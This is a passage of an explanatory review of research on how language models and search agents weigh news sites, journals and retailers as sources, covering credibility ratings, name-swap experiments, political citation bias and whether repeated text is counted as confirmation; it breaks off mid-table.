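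A model can also judge a site by its content. Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding AI Judgment*, gave three models text from the homepages of 2,302 news sites and asked whether each site was reliable. The models recognised 85% to 97% of the sites that NewsGuard considers unreliable. But GPT-4o mini also called 33% of the reliable sites unreliable, so at least some of its success came from a general tendency to rate sites as unreliable. All three models wrongly rated reliable sites as unreliable more often when the sites were right-leaning.

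The researchers also asked the models which words on the homepage had mattered most. For reliable sites, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 often gave "local news", while the words given for unreliable sites included "deep state" and "natural cures". A model's explanation may not match what influenced it, but if these are the real cues, looking like local news would help both our newsletter and a site that invents council votes.

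The published version, *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025), extends the comparison to six models and adds judgements by ordinary people. A summary on the researchers' university website, *The illusion of judgement in Large Language Models*, attributes the models' ratings to word associations rather than critical reasoning. But Yang and Menczer's models saw only a web address and still agreed moderately with experts, so they must have used something they had learned about the outlets. Word associations on the page therefore can't be the whole explanation.

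The type of story can still affect newer models' judgments. In *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, Lai (2026) asked four models whether individual articles were fake. GPT-5.2 wrongly called genuine entertainment stories fake more often than genuine hard news, by 8.8 percentage points, and for DeepSeek-V3.2 the gap was 10.1 points. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash showed no comparable difference.

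### What do the experts' ratings measure?

Most of these studies count a model as successful if it agrees with expert ratings, but those ratings measure more than accuracy. NewsGuard also considers editorial standards, corrections policies and transparency. According to Loru and colleagues, MBFC bases its credibility ratings on factual accuracy, bias, and a site's traffic and longevity. A model that matched MBFC perfectly would therefore have to give prominence some weight.

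Suppose our newsletter, which has few readers, started last year and has never published a corrections policy. It could lose points under either system even though it is accurate on planning, and a model that rated it poorly would then agree with the experts.

Ashkinaze and colleagues, who used the same combined expert scores as Yang and Menczer, take the broad agreement between rating organisations as a sign that the ratings reflect some underlying reliability. That is reasonable, but organisations with similar criteria would agree even if those criteria were only loosely related to accuracy.

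Rating organisations publish their verdicts, and other websites repeat them, so a model could match the experts just because those verdicts were in its training data. Yang and Menczer suspect that the models summarise descriptions of outlets from their training data. This would explain why the models agreed much more closely with one another (an average correlation of 0.79) than with the experts.

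We can estimate how closely the models' shared opinion matches the experts' scores. Suppose each model's rating is that shared opinion plus errors of its own. If two models correlate at 0.79, each correlates with the shared opinion at about √0.79 = 0.89. Since the models correlate with the experts at about 0.50, the shared opinion must correlate with the experts at about 0.50/0.89 = 0.56. So even without their individual errors, the models would still disagree with the experts a good deal. The shared opinion might be the outlets' general reputation online, or it might include a common political bias. It could in principle be closer to the truth than the experts' scores are, but the study did not test that.

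Popularity alone probably can't explain the models' ratings. Bhadani and colleagues found almost no correlation between a news site's audience and its NewsGuard score, so a model that simply preferred bigger sites should have agreed with the experts much less than these models did. Reputation is a better explanation. Unlike Dong and colleagues' study, these audits didn't check a sample of each outlet's claims, so they can't show whether the ratings also track accuracy.

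### Do models use their own judgements?

A model that can identify a bad source might still copy from it. *The SMeL Test* examines this with made-up documents about invented government agencies, crimes and disasters, so that models can't answer from memory. The documents imitate sources ranging from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and *The New York Times* to Reddit, 4chan, fan fiction and anonymous conspiracy theories. Each has a web address, and the researchers mixed them with irrelevant web pages.

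The test has three tasks, and in each the prompt tells the model to disregard untrustworthy sources. In the first, only an untrustworthy document contains the answer, and the model should say that it doesn't know. In the second, a trustworthy document and an untrustworthy one give slightly different figures, such as an annual budget of $11 billion or $9.5 billion, and the model should give the figure from the trustworthy document. In the third, the model writes a factual summary from a trustworthy document and an untrustworthy one, and should leave out anything that appears only in the untrustworthy one.

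The table gives the error rates when the untrustworthy document was fan fiction and the trustworthy one, if any, was from *Britannica*.

| Task | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the fan fiction has the answer | 99.8% | 71.3% | 99.8% |
| The two documents disagree | 24.3% | 6.7% | 2.8% |
| Summary of both documents | 29.5% | 6.7% | 48.7% |

When the encyclopedia and the fan fiction disagreed, OpenAI's o3 nearly always chose the encyclopedia, so it could evidently tell which source was better. But it almost always copied from the fan fiction when no other source contradicted it. The models could rank two sources, but they rarely treated a source as too poor to use. This matters for small sources, because a false report about one town's planning decisions may be the only page a search finds.

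Models that reason step by step before answering did better overall, apparently because they could refer back to their own assessments of the sources. But they didn't always use those assessments. While planning one summary, Gemini 2.5 Pro noted that fan fiction is creative writing and should be treated with caution, but it then included a grant programme that appeared only in the fan fiction.

The researchers also paired 413 real articles from unreliable websites with Reuters articles on the same subjects, and inserted a contradictory detail into each pair, such as the colour of somebody's shirt. Gemini's error rate was 24%, up from an average of 9% on the artificial documents, and GPT-4o's was 29%, up from 20%. The researchers suggest this was because the real articles were more alike in style. If so, the models had been relying partly on style, even though every document came with an address.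 Some of Gemini's errors were refusals to choose. In one case it described the Reuters article as more trustworthy but still answered that it didn't know.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better. The test also includes no obscure but accurate sources. A model could do well by following reputation or style. Popularity alone would not be enough, because Reddit and 4chan are also very large sites.

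Ashkinaze and colleagues tried to distinguish between a model misjudging a source and a model judging it correctly but then ignoring that judgement. In the basic version of their experiment, models saw a numerical claim with the name of a site, and they hardly responded to the source. In another version, the prompt told the model to rate the site's reliability from 0 to 1 before revising its answer, and to revise it more for more reliable sites.

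The models' ratings were moderately accurate, correlating at 0.41 with the experts' scores. How far a model moved correlated at 0.46 with its own rating of the site, but at only 0.09 with the experts' score, up from 0.03 in the basic version. The models therefore had some knowledge of which sites were reliable, but they made little use of it unless the prompt told them to, and even then they used it imperfectly.

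Ashkinaze and colleagues compare the 0.46 with a maximum of 1, which is probably too strict. How far a model moves its estimate also depends on the question. A revised estimate of a country's population can change by millions, while a teacher-to-pupil ratio changes by a few units, so even an ideal model would score well below 1. A fairer measure compares pairs of trials that have the same question and claim but different sites. In the basic version, the models moved further for the more reliable site in only 51% to 52% of pairs, counting ties as half, so differences in scale between questions don't fully explain the weak response there.

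The result also didn't depend on presenting the claim as hearsay. The two models tested responded to sources much as before when the prompt said a web search had confirmed what the site reported, or presented the claim as a search result.

Larger and newer models were better at recognising good claims but no better at distinguishing good sources. When its first answer was correct and the site's claim was false, GPT-5 kept its answer 92% of the time, compared with 53% for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that better reasoning helps a model check a claim against what it has learned, while judging a source requires specific knowledge about that source. A model can rarely check our newsletter's claims this way, so it has to rely on what it knows about the newsletter.

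*Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish* (Karakaş and Şimşek, 2026) tested whether trust in a source affects the choice between two Turkish past-tense endings, -DI and -mIş. Traditionally, -DI suggests direct evidence or strong commitment to a statement, and -mIş suggests hearsay or inference. In the study, 75 native speakers finished sentences such as "According to the municipality's SMS alert, the water …" or "According to the lady next door, the water …". When they used one of the two endings, they chose -DI 68% of the time after an official source and 52% after an informal one.

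Ten language models did not reliably do the same. The clearest shift was in Gemma 3 (27 billion parameters), which used -DI 98% of the time after official sources and 84% after informal ones when the prompt asked for the past tense. With a more open prompt, another model shifted in the opposite direction. When the models had to pick one of the two endings, none showed a statistically reliable shift after the researchers corrected for the number of models tested. Several were small models that often failed to produce a usable answer, so we can learn little from the study about the best current ones. The researchers also treated official sources as trustworthy and neighbours as less so, without giving either a track record.

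### Giving the model a track record

If a prompt states how often a source has been right, the model doesn't need to know the source's reputation. Suppose you think there is a 30% chance that the council approved the flats, and the newsletter reports that it did. If the newsletter is right 95% of the time on yes-or-no questions, whichever answer is true, its report multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.05 = 19 and should raise your estimate to 89%. A report from a source that is right 55% of the time multiplies the odds by only about 1.2, which should raise your estimate to 34%.

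Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, gave models a similar problem about a coin with an unknown bias. The prompt stated that independent checks had found a source's earlier reports accurate 95% or 55% of the time, and that the source now gave a certain probability of heads. The researchers then showed the model the results of 16 tosses and measured how many tosses the source's word was worth. If its word is worth w tosses, it gives a probability s, and a share k of m new tosses are heads, the model's new estimate will be roughly:

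(w × s + m × k)/(w + m)

For example, the source might say the chance of heads is 75%, but only 4 of the 16 tosses come up heads. A model that gives the source's claim the same weight as 11 tosses would lower its estimate to about 45%, while one that gives it the weight of 288 tosses would lower it only to about 72%. These were the lowest and highest weights among the five models that revised their estimates. A sixth, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, didn't change its estimate.

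An ideal observer would discount the source's figure at the start, to allow for the chance that it is wrong, and then drop it if the tosses contradicted it. Of the six models, only Qwen3-32B did both. When the researchers asked for the probability of heads on the next toss instead of the expected number in the next 100, Llama did revise its estimate, and the weight the other models gave the source's figure fell by factors of 3 to 29. The two questions are equivalent, so the models don't derive a fixed level of trust in the source from its stated accuracy.

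Models did better when they could see a source's record. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, gave six models a log of river forecasts by two villagers in a fictional valley. Each villager had made one yes-or-no forecast a week for 20 weeks. One had been right 18 times and the other 10 times, which is no better than chance. The models then rated, from 0 to 100, how likely various new claims were when one villager or the other endorsed them.

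All six models gave more credit to a new river forecast if it came from the villager who was the better forecaster. The difference ranged from 15 points for Llama 3.3 to 41 for Qwen3.5. It should be about 40 points if both outcomes seemed equally likely beforehand, since one villager was right 90% of the time and the other 50%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also close to that, at 38 points, but GPT-5's difference was only about half as large as it should be, at 19. When the researcher asked which villager to consult, the models chose the better forecaster at least 96% of the time. According to Guan, *Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also shows that models can base their trust in peers on earlier interactions.

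Guan also tested whether the models would extend this trust to other subjects. The villagers explained local events, such as a recurring fever, by either natural causes (conditions in the goat pens) or spiritual ones (spirits of the burial ground). The prompt never revealed the true cause.

| Model | New river forecasts | Natural causes | Spiritual causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 24.5 | 0.3 |
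| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.8 | 22.7 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5 | 19.3 | 20.2 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.2 | 30.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 41.1 | 18.2 | 1.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 15.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

Each figure is the number of points a claim gained when the better forecaster endorsed it instead of the other villager. The low figures for spiritual causes are partly to be expected, because the models rated those claims almost impossible to begin with. When Guan told the models to answer as residents of a village where people accept that spirits exist, they gave the spiritual claims much higher starting ratings. Even then, four of the five models that had applied the forecasting record to claims about natural causes applied it less to claims about spiritual ones.

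The column for natural causes is more relevant to ordinary sources, whose reliability also varies by subject. On the unfamiliar subject, Sonnet and Qwen gave the better forecaster clearly less credit than on the river, Llama gave almost none, and GPT-5 and DeepSeek gave about as much. These last two models appear to have treated accuracy on one subject as accuracy in general, though the comparison is rough because the claims may not have been equally plausible to begin with.

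The forecaster's stated method also changed the results. When the better forecaster credited the forecasts to a river spirit instead of a marked post in the water, their advantage on natural causes fell by about 5 to 18 points. This could be reasonable, since a person who takes advice from spirits might be a poor judge of what causes fevers. But in two models, claiming an "intuitive sense" of the river lowered trust about as much as crediting the spirit did, so those models may have trusted the forecaster less because nobody could check the method.

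In another of Guan's experiments, the models were given each source's role but no track record. They rated vague New Age statements attributed to either a scientist or a spiritual leader. In earlier research, 10,195 people in 24 countries found the scientist more credible. The models mostly preferred the spiritual leader, but when Guan rewrote the statements in the vocabulary of physics, they mostly preferred the scientist. Both sets of statements were meaningless by design, and there were only two in each. The models had no evidence that either speaker was right, but they seem to have given higher ratings when the speaker's role suited the subject, much as Khan and colleagues' models preferred a medical journal for medical papers.

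## Which sources do models favour when the content is equal?

A model that picks papers from the *New England Journal of Medicine* may be responding to the papers or to the journal's name. To find out which, researchers change only the name attached to the text. If the model's choice changes, the name must be responsible. Many models tend to pick the first option or the last, so researchers usually show each pair of options in both orders and average the results.

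Even a very vague source label can affect a model's judgement. AlphaGalileo's *AI evaluates texts without bias—until source is revealed* describes an experiment in which most models agreed slightly less with an argument when the prompt attributed it to another AI.

### Invented newspapers, agencies and people

Real sources have reputations, so Schuster and colleagues invented theirs. They tested 13 open-weight models (ones anyone can download) with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model two tables about the same invented person, building or company, with one detail changed between them. For example, one table gave Sarah Kim's date of birth as 15 October 1986 and the other as 14 August 1987. They then asked the model when she was born.

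The researchers measured how much the answer changed when they added sources:

source preference = P(A, with sources) − P(A, without sources)

P(A) is the probability a model gives to table A's answer, as a share of the total for both answers. Suppose P(A) is 60% when neither table has a source, perhaps because table A comes first. If P(A) rises to 72% when table A comes from a government registry and table B from a social media user, the model's preference for the registry is 12 percentage points. The researchers averaged this preference over 7,440 pairs of tables, each in both orders.

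Overall, the models put government agencies first and newspapers second, followed by named individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both agencies and newspapers to either kind of individual. The overall order stayed the same when the researchers reworded the instructions or changed the answer labels.

All 13 models preferred a table with any kind of source to one marked "No source available". In the smallest Gemma 3 model, this effect was much larger than the difference between types of source. A table attributed to a government agency gained 29.6 points against one with no source, but only 3.4 points against one attributed to a social media user.

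The researchers then compared sources of the same type with different audiences. The smaller newspapers had circulations of 100 to 5,000 and the larger ones 25,000 to 600,000. The less popular social media accounts had fewer than 100 followers and the more popular ones had at least 1,000. In this test, all 13 models leaned towards the larger source. The preference disappeared when the researchers relabelled the circulation figure as an "Article ID", which is good evidence that the models were using prominence itself and not just responding to a bigger number.

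Being local helped much less. The researchers named some newspapers after the place they were writing about and others after a different place. Most models preferred the local paper, but only slightly. Academic titles, age and gender also had weak effects. Our newsletter, with its few hundred readers, would therefore be at a disadvantage with every model because it is small, and would gain only a little from being local. On one town's planning decisions, being local is probably a better sign of accuracy than size, although the experiment couldn't test this.

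The models' behaviour didn't always match their explicit judgements of sources. The researchers asked them directly which of two sources was more credible, for 15 kinds of comparison. Of the 195 combinations of model and comparison, 139 showed a significantly stronger preference in the same direction as before, but 38 switched from a significant preference for one source to a significant preference for the other. A model's explicit ratings of news outlets may therefore be a poor guide to how it treats them when answering questions.

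Forcing the models to choose might have exaggerated these preferences, since nothing in the tables showed which answer was right. The researchers therefore added the option "Can't be answered". Nine of the 13 models gave it a probability below 15% when the tables had sources, and the other four gave it between 40% and 56%. Eleven models ranked the four types of source in the same order as before.

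The models date from 2024 and 2025 and had to answer without reasoning step by step. Repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse their preferences.

### Real names and their credentials

Khan and colleagues tested 12 models from six developers on real sources. In some tests, they asked a model directly which source was better. In others, they attached different source names to two versions of the same news story, research paper or product description, and asked which version was of higher quality. In this second kind of test, the *New England Journal of Medicine* scored much higher on medical papers than on computer vision papers. Similarly, the models chose the electronics retailer Best Buy 97% of the time for electronics and 51% for groceries.

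This sensitivity to the subject is a good sign but was uneven. For papers on computational linguistics, the models ranked *Symmetry*, a journal of physics and mathematics, above a specialist conference on machine translation. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models may favour prestige or be unfamiliar with some of the specialist venues.

The form of the name also mattered. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time when the label gave its full name, but only 53% when the label gave its X handle, @apfactcheck. The model apparently didn't connect the handle with the organisation. An impostor could also choose a name similar to a trusted source's so that a model confuses the two.

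The researchers then replaced the names with facts about the sources. Some models favoured outlets with more followers on social media and others favoured those with fewer. GPT-4.1 Mini favoured outlets with fewer followers when asked directly, but gave more weight to higher counts when choosing between articles. Models often responded differently to an outlet's age than to its founding year, although both give the same information.

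The models used only the h5-index consistently. A journal's h5-index is the largest number h for which h of its papers from the past five years have at least h citations each. Khan and colleagues treat a preference for a higher h5-index as rational. But the index measures how much other researchers cite a journal, and it tends to be higher for journals that publish more papers. It therefore reflects prominence more than accuracy, although the two may be correlated in science.

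The mixed results for followers seem to conflict with those of Schuster and colleagues, whose models all preferred the more popular accounts. This may be because Khan and colleagues used the follower counts of established news outlets, while Schuster and colleagues compared accounts with almost no followers to accounts with at least 1,000. Models may respond more to the difference between an unknown source and a known one than to the difference between two large ones. The tasks also differed, with one about journalistic standards and the other about a disputed fact.

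### Left-leaning and right-leaning news

The website AllSides collects coverage of the same events from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. For each of 3,855 events, Khan and colleagues gave their models one article of each kind and asked them to pick one. The articles differed in content, so the researchers compared the models' choices with the outlets' names hidden, shown and swapped.

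Showing the outlets' names substantially affected the models' choices, and most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets. When the researchers put those outlets' names on right-leaning articles, the models still tended to favour the articles with those names.

Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, found a similar pattern in citations. They gave five models a question and two short news passages about the same event, one from each side of politics, and asked for an answer with citations. If L is the number of citations to left-leaning passages and R the number to right-leaning ones, their measure of bias is:

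(L − R)/(L + R) × 100

All five models favoured left-leaning passages, with scores between 5.0 and 10.6. The bias was modest, since a score of 10.6 means about 55% of citations went to left-leaning passages and 45% to right-leaning ones. It shrank considerably when the researchers removed the outlets' names, and almost reversed when they swapped the names. Traditional search methods, which compare a document with the query, scored within about 3 points of zero whichever names the passages had.

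The researchers also tested whether models could tell which side a passage came from. GPT-4o was right 99.8% of the time when it saw only the outlet's name and 63.6% of the time when it saw only the text, compared with 50% for guessing. The comparison favours the names because the correct labels come from ratings of outlets and may not fit every article. Still, the gap suggests that the name gave the models much more information about the side than the text did.

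Neither study shows whether the models favoured outlets for their politics or their reliability. If the left-leaning outlets in these samples were more accurate, a model that favoured accurate sources would also cite them more often. But politics probably explains some of the preference, because Yang and Menczer found that most of the models in their audit favoured left-leaning sites more than experts' ratings did.

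### Agents that search the web

In all of these experiments, the researchers chose the texts. Song and colleagues instead let 12 models search the live web and decide what to show the user. The models received 4,822 requests for products, hotels or academic papers. Each search returned up to ten results, each with a title, a short extract and a web address, and the model could select as many as it liked.

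Real search results are never identical, so the researchers compared results from different sites that met exactly the same user requirements. Another model, which couldn't see the sources, judged which requirements each result met. The researchers also repeated each choice with the list in different orders, so that every result appeared once in every position.

Some sites face tougher competition than others, so the researchers calculated a rating β for each site, much as chess players get ratings from their games. An average site has a rating of 0. When a site competes with an average one, the agent may select only this site's result, select only the other one, or treat the two alike. The chances of these outcomes are proportional to e^β, 1 and νe^(β/2), where a larger ν makes ties more common. The site's preference score is the chance of the first outcome minus the chance of the second:

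τ = (e^β − 1)/(e^β + 1 + νe^(β/2))

For example, if β = 1 and ν = 4, the score is about 0.17, meaning the agent selects the site's results 17 percentage points more often than an average site's.

| Site | Type of request | Share of search results | Preference score across the 12 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Products | 12.2% | −6 to +27 |
| Walmart | Products | 6.5% | +11 to +25 |
| YouTube | Products | 2.6% | −35 to −12 |
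| Facebook | Hotels | 6.5% | −52 to −19 |
| Expedia | Hotels | 4.3% | −21 to −3 |
| Booking.com | Hotels | 3.5% | +6 to +21 |
| Medium | Papers | 3.9% | −26 to −5 |
| ACL Anthology | Papers | 2.2% | +16 to +47 |
| Reddit | Papers | 2.0% | −38 to −21 |

The agents largely agreed with one another. Some differences between similar sites may be smaller than they look. For example, all 12 agents clearly preferred Walmart and only two clearly preferred Target, but Target's score was above zero for 11 of the 12. Target also appeared in fewer results, so its estimates are less certain.

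These preferences could leave users with worse results. The researchers compared pairs in which one result met exactly one requirement fewer than the other, and counted only the cases where the agent selected one result but not the other. When the worse result came from a preferred site and the better one from a site that the agent tended to avoid, the agent selected the worse result 68% of the time. When the sites were the other way round, it did so only 2% of the time. For two neutral sites the figure was 19%. (These are medians across the different agents and types of request.)

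The 68% doesn't measure the effect of the name alone, because the researchers used the same searches to decide which sites each agent preferred. If a site's listings were better in some way the requirements missed, this would have raised the site's score and also helped its listings win these comparisons.

The researchers therefore ran two further tests. In the first, they hid all names and addresses from 11 of the agents and then restored them. Restoring them raised the scores of preferred sites by 5.8 points on average and lowered those of avoided sites by 5.9. Among the most common sites, typical scores were +15 for preferred sites and −18 for avoided ones, so the names may account for only about a third of the preference. The estimate is rough because the two sets of figures cover different sites and an agent might still recognise a site from its style when the name is hidden.

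The second test provides the clearest evidence that the name affects the choice. The researchers took pairs of results that met the same requirements, removed the sites' names from the text and swapped the addresses, so each result appeared with a preferred site's address and with an avoided site's, in both positions. Every agent, for every type of request, chose the same result more often when it had the preferred address, although three of the 36 differences were small enough to be due to chance. The difference was 19 to 65 points for products, 9 to 21 for papers and 2.5 to 24 for hotels. The agents had to choose one of two results, which may make the effect larger than in an ordinary search.

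### Telling a model to ignore the source

Simple instructions did not remove these preferences. When Khan and colleagues told their models not to favour any news source, the models' choices changed little, and some favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets even more. In nearly all of Dai and colleagues' tests, asking for unbiased citations made the bias stronger. Asking the model to analyse the political bias of each passage first didn't help either.

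The models could follow other instructions about what to choose. Khan and colleagues also asked them to choose between sellers of the same product on Amazon. When the prompt told GPT-4.1 Nano to prioritise price, it chose the cheapest offer 70% of the time, up from 48%. It may be easier for a model to give weight to a stated factor than to ignore one that already affects its choices.

Agents rely on a source's name when details are missing, so another approach is to supply those details. Song and colleagues asked an agent for a children's shirt under $50 and gave it two results, neither of which listed a price. The agent chose the one from Walmart, citing "typical Walmart pricing". In pairs like this, five models selected the preferred site's product 69% to 96% of the time. When the researchers added the same suitable price to both products, those figures fell by 3 to 28 percentage points.

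Telling the models that a site's address had nothing to do with price made almost no difference. Telling them that the retailer they disfavoured was usually cheap reduced the preference by 7 to 23 points, but the researchers had to know which retailer that was, and the statement would mislead the models if that retailer was expensive.

A developer could instead hide the sources' names. Dai and colleagues advise against this because names help a model distinguish reputable journalism from unverified sources. If a model saw only the text, it would have no basis for treating our newsletter differently from an anonymous account that invents council votes in the same style.

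### How a good record becomes a shortcut

Song and colleagues also created a source preference from scratch by training three models, with 8 or 9 billion parameters, on 5,000 pairs of products. In every pair, one product met one more requirement than the other, and the researchers labelled it the better choice. They attributed the products to invented sources, such as Kelto and Varnis, and varied how often each source had the better product.

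They then tested the models on new pairs in which both products met the same requirements.

| How often the source had the better product in training | How often the models chose it when the products were equal |
|---|---|
| 80% | 70% to 75% |
| 50% | 49% to 51% |
| 20% | 25% to 29% |

Before this training, the models had no preference between the invented sources. Both names appeared in every training pair, so neither can have become more prominent. The models must have learned from the sources' track records, much as Krasheninnikov and colleagues' models learned which tags marked correct definitions.

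Song and colleagues call the source a shortcut because the models relied on it even when it had no bearing on which product was better. But in real searches, product descriptions leave a lot out, so a seller's good record is a reasonable way to break a tie. The shortcut does harm when the source outweighs the product information given to the model.

The same training could change preferences for real companies. Before training, the models chose Amazon over eBay, Etsy and AliExpress 54% to 63% of the time when the products were equally good. This fell to 50% to 52% after training in which Amazon had the better product in half the pairs, and to 18% to 25% after training in which it had the better product in only 20% of them.

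Models may have acquired their existing preferences in a similar way, because the preferred sites tended to have better results. Among the 20 most common sites in each agent's searches, a site's preference score correlated with the average share of requirements that its results met, at 0.78 for products, 0.60 for hotels and 0.68 for papers. The agents' preferences therefore look more sensible than they would from the 68% figure alone.

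In the matched comparisons, the model that judged the requirements sometimes made mistakes. When it rates two results as equal, the one from the site with better results overall is more likely to be the better of the two. Some of the apparent preference for certain sites could therefore be a response to real differences in quality. The test with swapped addresses avoids this problem because it compares each result with itself.

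The correlation doesn't show that agents prefer reliable sites. It fell to 0.58 for products and 0.47 for hotels when the researchers included 30 sites instead of 20. More importantly, the judging model checked only whether the title and extract appeared to meet the request, so a hotel site that falsely advertised a pool would get credit for having one. Song and colleagues also caution that the correlation doesn't explain why the preferences arose.

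### Prominence, reputation or accuracy?

The circulation and follower tests show that models use prominence when they know little else about a source, but prominence doesn't fully explain their preferences among real sources. Most of Song and colleagues' agents avoided YouTube and Reddit for all three types of request, even though these are two of the most visited sites in the world. Avoiding them may be sensible, since Reddit doesn't take hotel bookings, for example, but a model that simply favoured famous sites would not have done so.

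Khan and colleagues also tested whether models prefer the outlets whose names appear most often near the words "journalistic standards". They counted these appearances in ten large collections of training text. Fox News had a higher count than CNN or the BBC, but the models ranked it low and the other two high. The counts don't distinguish praise from criticism or show how often each outlet's name appears overall. But the result fits the idea that models absorb an outlet's reputation, which depends on what people write about it as well as how much.

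None of these four studies measured accuracy. A model that picks our newspaper's version of a report over an identical one from our newsletter may have learned how reliable the newspaper is overall, or only that it is famous. The preference is harmless while the reports are identical, but it would do harm if the two publications disagreed about a planning decision.

Stronger preferences don't necessarily mean better judgement. Khan and colleagues found stronger preferences in larger models, as did Dai and colleagues, and Song and colleagues found them in newer Qwen and Llama models. Ashkinaze and colleagues, who did have reliability ratings, found that larger and newer models were no better at telling good sources from bad ones.

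Ashkinaze and colleagues' models also barely responded to the source, which seems hard to reconcile with differences of up to 65 points in Song and colleagues' test. The explanation may be that the models had different amounts of other information. Ashkinaze and colleagues' models could compare a source's figure with their own answer. Schuster and colleagues' models had to choose between two equally plausible claims about a person who didn't exist, and Song and colleagues' agents relied less on the retailer once they could see a price. If so, a source's name matters most on subjects a model knows little about, such as the decisions of one town's council.

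## Do models count repetition as confirmation?

When documents disagree, a model may respond to how many of them give each answer as well as to who wrote them. Whether the more common answer deserves more trust depends on how the writers arrived at it.

### When does another source add evidence?

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how someone who knows nothing about a subject should choose between experts who disagree. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Their agreement adds nothing to the guru's word, however many followers there are, so a group's size is not always a reason to side with it.

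Suppose source X reports a claim and source Y then reports it too. By Bayes' rule, the two reports together multiply the odds that the claim is true by:

[P(X reports it | true) / P(X reports it | false)] × [P(Y agrees with X | true) / P(Y agrees with X | false)]

If Y copies everything X publishes, both probabilities in the second bracket are 1, so Y's report leaves the odds unchanged. The odds also stay the same if Y copies 40% of X's true reports and 40% of its false ones. If Y's editor checks the reports and reprints 90% of the true ones but only 60% of the false ones, a reprint multiplies the odds by 1.5.

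Suppose three regional news sites report that the council rejected the flats, while our newsletter reports that it approved them. Each site is right 80% of the time on such questions, the newsletter is right 95% of the time, and the two outcomes seemed equally likely beforehand. If all four sources are independent, each site's report multiplies the odds of a rejection by 0.8/0.2 = 4, so together the three multiply them by 64. The newsletter's report, as before, multiplies the odds of an approval by 19. The odds then favour rejection by 64 to 19, a probability of 77%. If two of the sites copied the third, the three reports together multiply the odds of a rejection by only 4, and the odds favour approval by 19 to 4, a probability of 83%.

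Even slight dependence can change the answer. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, model several reports that draw on one original, each adding random errors. If we apply their model to the three sites, a correlation of 0.1 between any two sites being right makes the odds nearly even, at about 20 to 19. All three sites would be wrong 0.8% of the time if they were independent, but 2.7% of the time with that correlation.

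Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, argues that the principle behind Goldman's conclusion is not true in general, and gives a qualified defence of going by the numbers. Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, discusses Jennifer Lackey's related objection that people who rely on somebody else may first have checked the answer or that person's reliability, in which case their agreement adds evidence. This is a good reason not to ignore every reprint, but Goldman's formula already allows for it, as the example of the careful editor shows.

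Sources can also be dependent without copying one another. Barnett imagines that millions of people tell the sex of a chicken from its strut, while one person uses its head movements. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and everyone applies their method perfectly. If the millions say "male" and the one person says "female", the chicken is about equally likely to be either, because anyone who knew one strut-watcher's answer could have predicted all the others. The same would apply to websites that take their figures from one database.

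### Two accounts, or one account twice

Schuster and colleagues used invented sources to test whether models respond to the number of sources or to repeated text. They paired a government agency's table with a conflicting one from a social media account, then strengthened the social media side in three ways and measured how much the models' preference shifted.

| What the model saw on the social media side | Average shift, in percentage points |
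|---|---|
| Two accounts, each with its own copy of the table | 33.90 |
| Two accounts, both named above a single table | 6.17 |
| One account, with its table shown twice | 30.04 |

The models' preferences shifted substantially only when the text appeared twice. A model that counted sources would respond about equally to two accounts whether they shared one table or had a copy each, and would ignore a second copy from the same account. With two copies of the table, a second account added only about 4 points. All 13 models preferred the repeated social media claim to the agency's, even when both copies came from the same account. They also mostly preferred a repeated table with no source to a single table with a source.

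It's unclear how much weight two accounts should get here. If two people looked up the same birth date independently, their agreement would provide some confirmation, but two anonymous accounts with identical tables may well have copied each other. The test with a single account is therefore the clearest evidence of a mistake.

People similarly rate statements they have encountered before as truer than new ones, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *CogBias* (2026) cites a meta-analysis that found an average effect of half a standard deviation, and notes that the effect persists even when a statement contradicts what people already know. One explanation is that repetition makes a statement easier to process, and people mistake this ease for a sign of truth. The experiments with models don't show that their behaviour has the same cause. The models also received both copies side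 by side, so they had all the information needed to recognise the repetition.

Schuster and colleagues told the models to assess the credibility of each source and not to let simple repetition influence them. This weakened the effect, but only the largest Llama model, with 70 billion parameters, went back to its original ranking of sources.

Training worked better. The researchers made two copies of the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, and trained one (the student) to imitate the other (the teacher). Training minimised:

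0.2 × D(teacher without repetition, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher without repetition, student with repetition)

Here D measures the difference between two sets of answer probabilities. The first term keeps the model's original source preferences, and the second trains it to answer as though the repeated table had appeared only once. The training examples used newspapers and named individuals, and the test used government agencies and social media accounts.

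Combined with a prompt about credibility, this training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2%. That figure comes from comparisons between an agency and a table with no source, where the shift fell from 45.9 to 9.55 points and the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the agency. But the student learned to ignore repetition rather than to recognise copying. After training, two accounts with separate tables also had less influence, so the model might give too little weight to sources that confirmed a claim independently.

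These results come from open-weight models that had to choose between two answers without reasoning first, and the researchers trained only one small model. Later studies in 2026 tested more natural text and models that can reason.

### Reprinted and reworded news

Repeated text is common in the news. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) linked 18.9% of 200,000 English-language articles published between 2017 and 2019 to a near-copy from another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample left out most of the larger collection and so missed many copies. In a labelled sample of 150 matched pairs, 52 were copies of the same news agency story and 40 came from newspapers with the same owner.

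They then told four models about invented people and asked whether each claim was true. The table shows how often the models accepted 80 false claims.

| Reports in the prompt | Llama 3.2 (3B) | phi4 (14B) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
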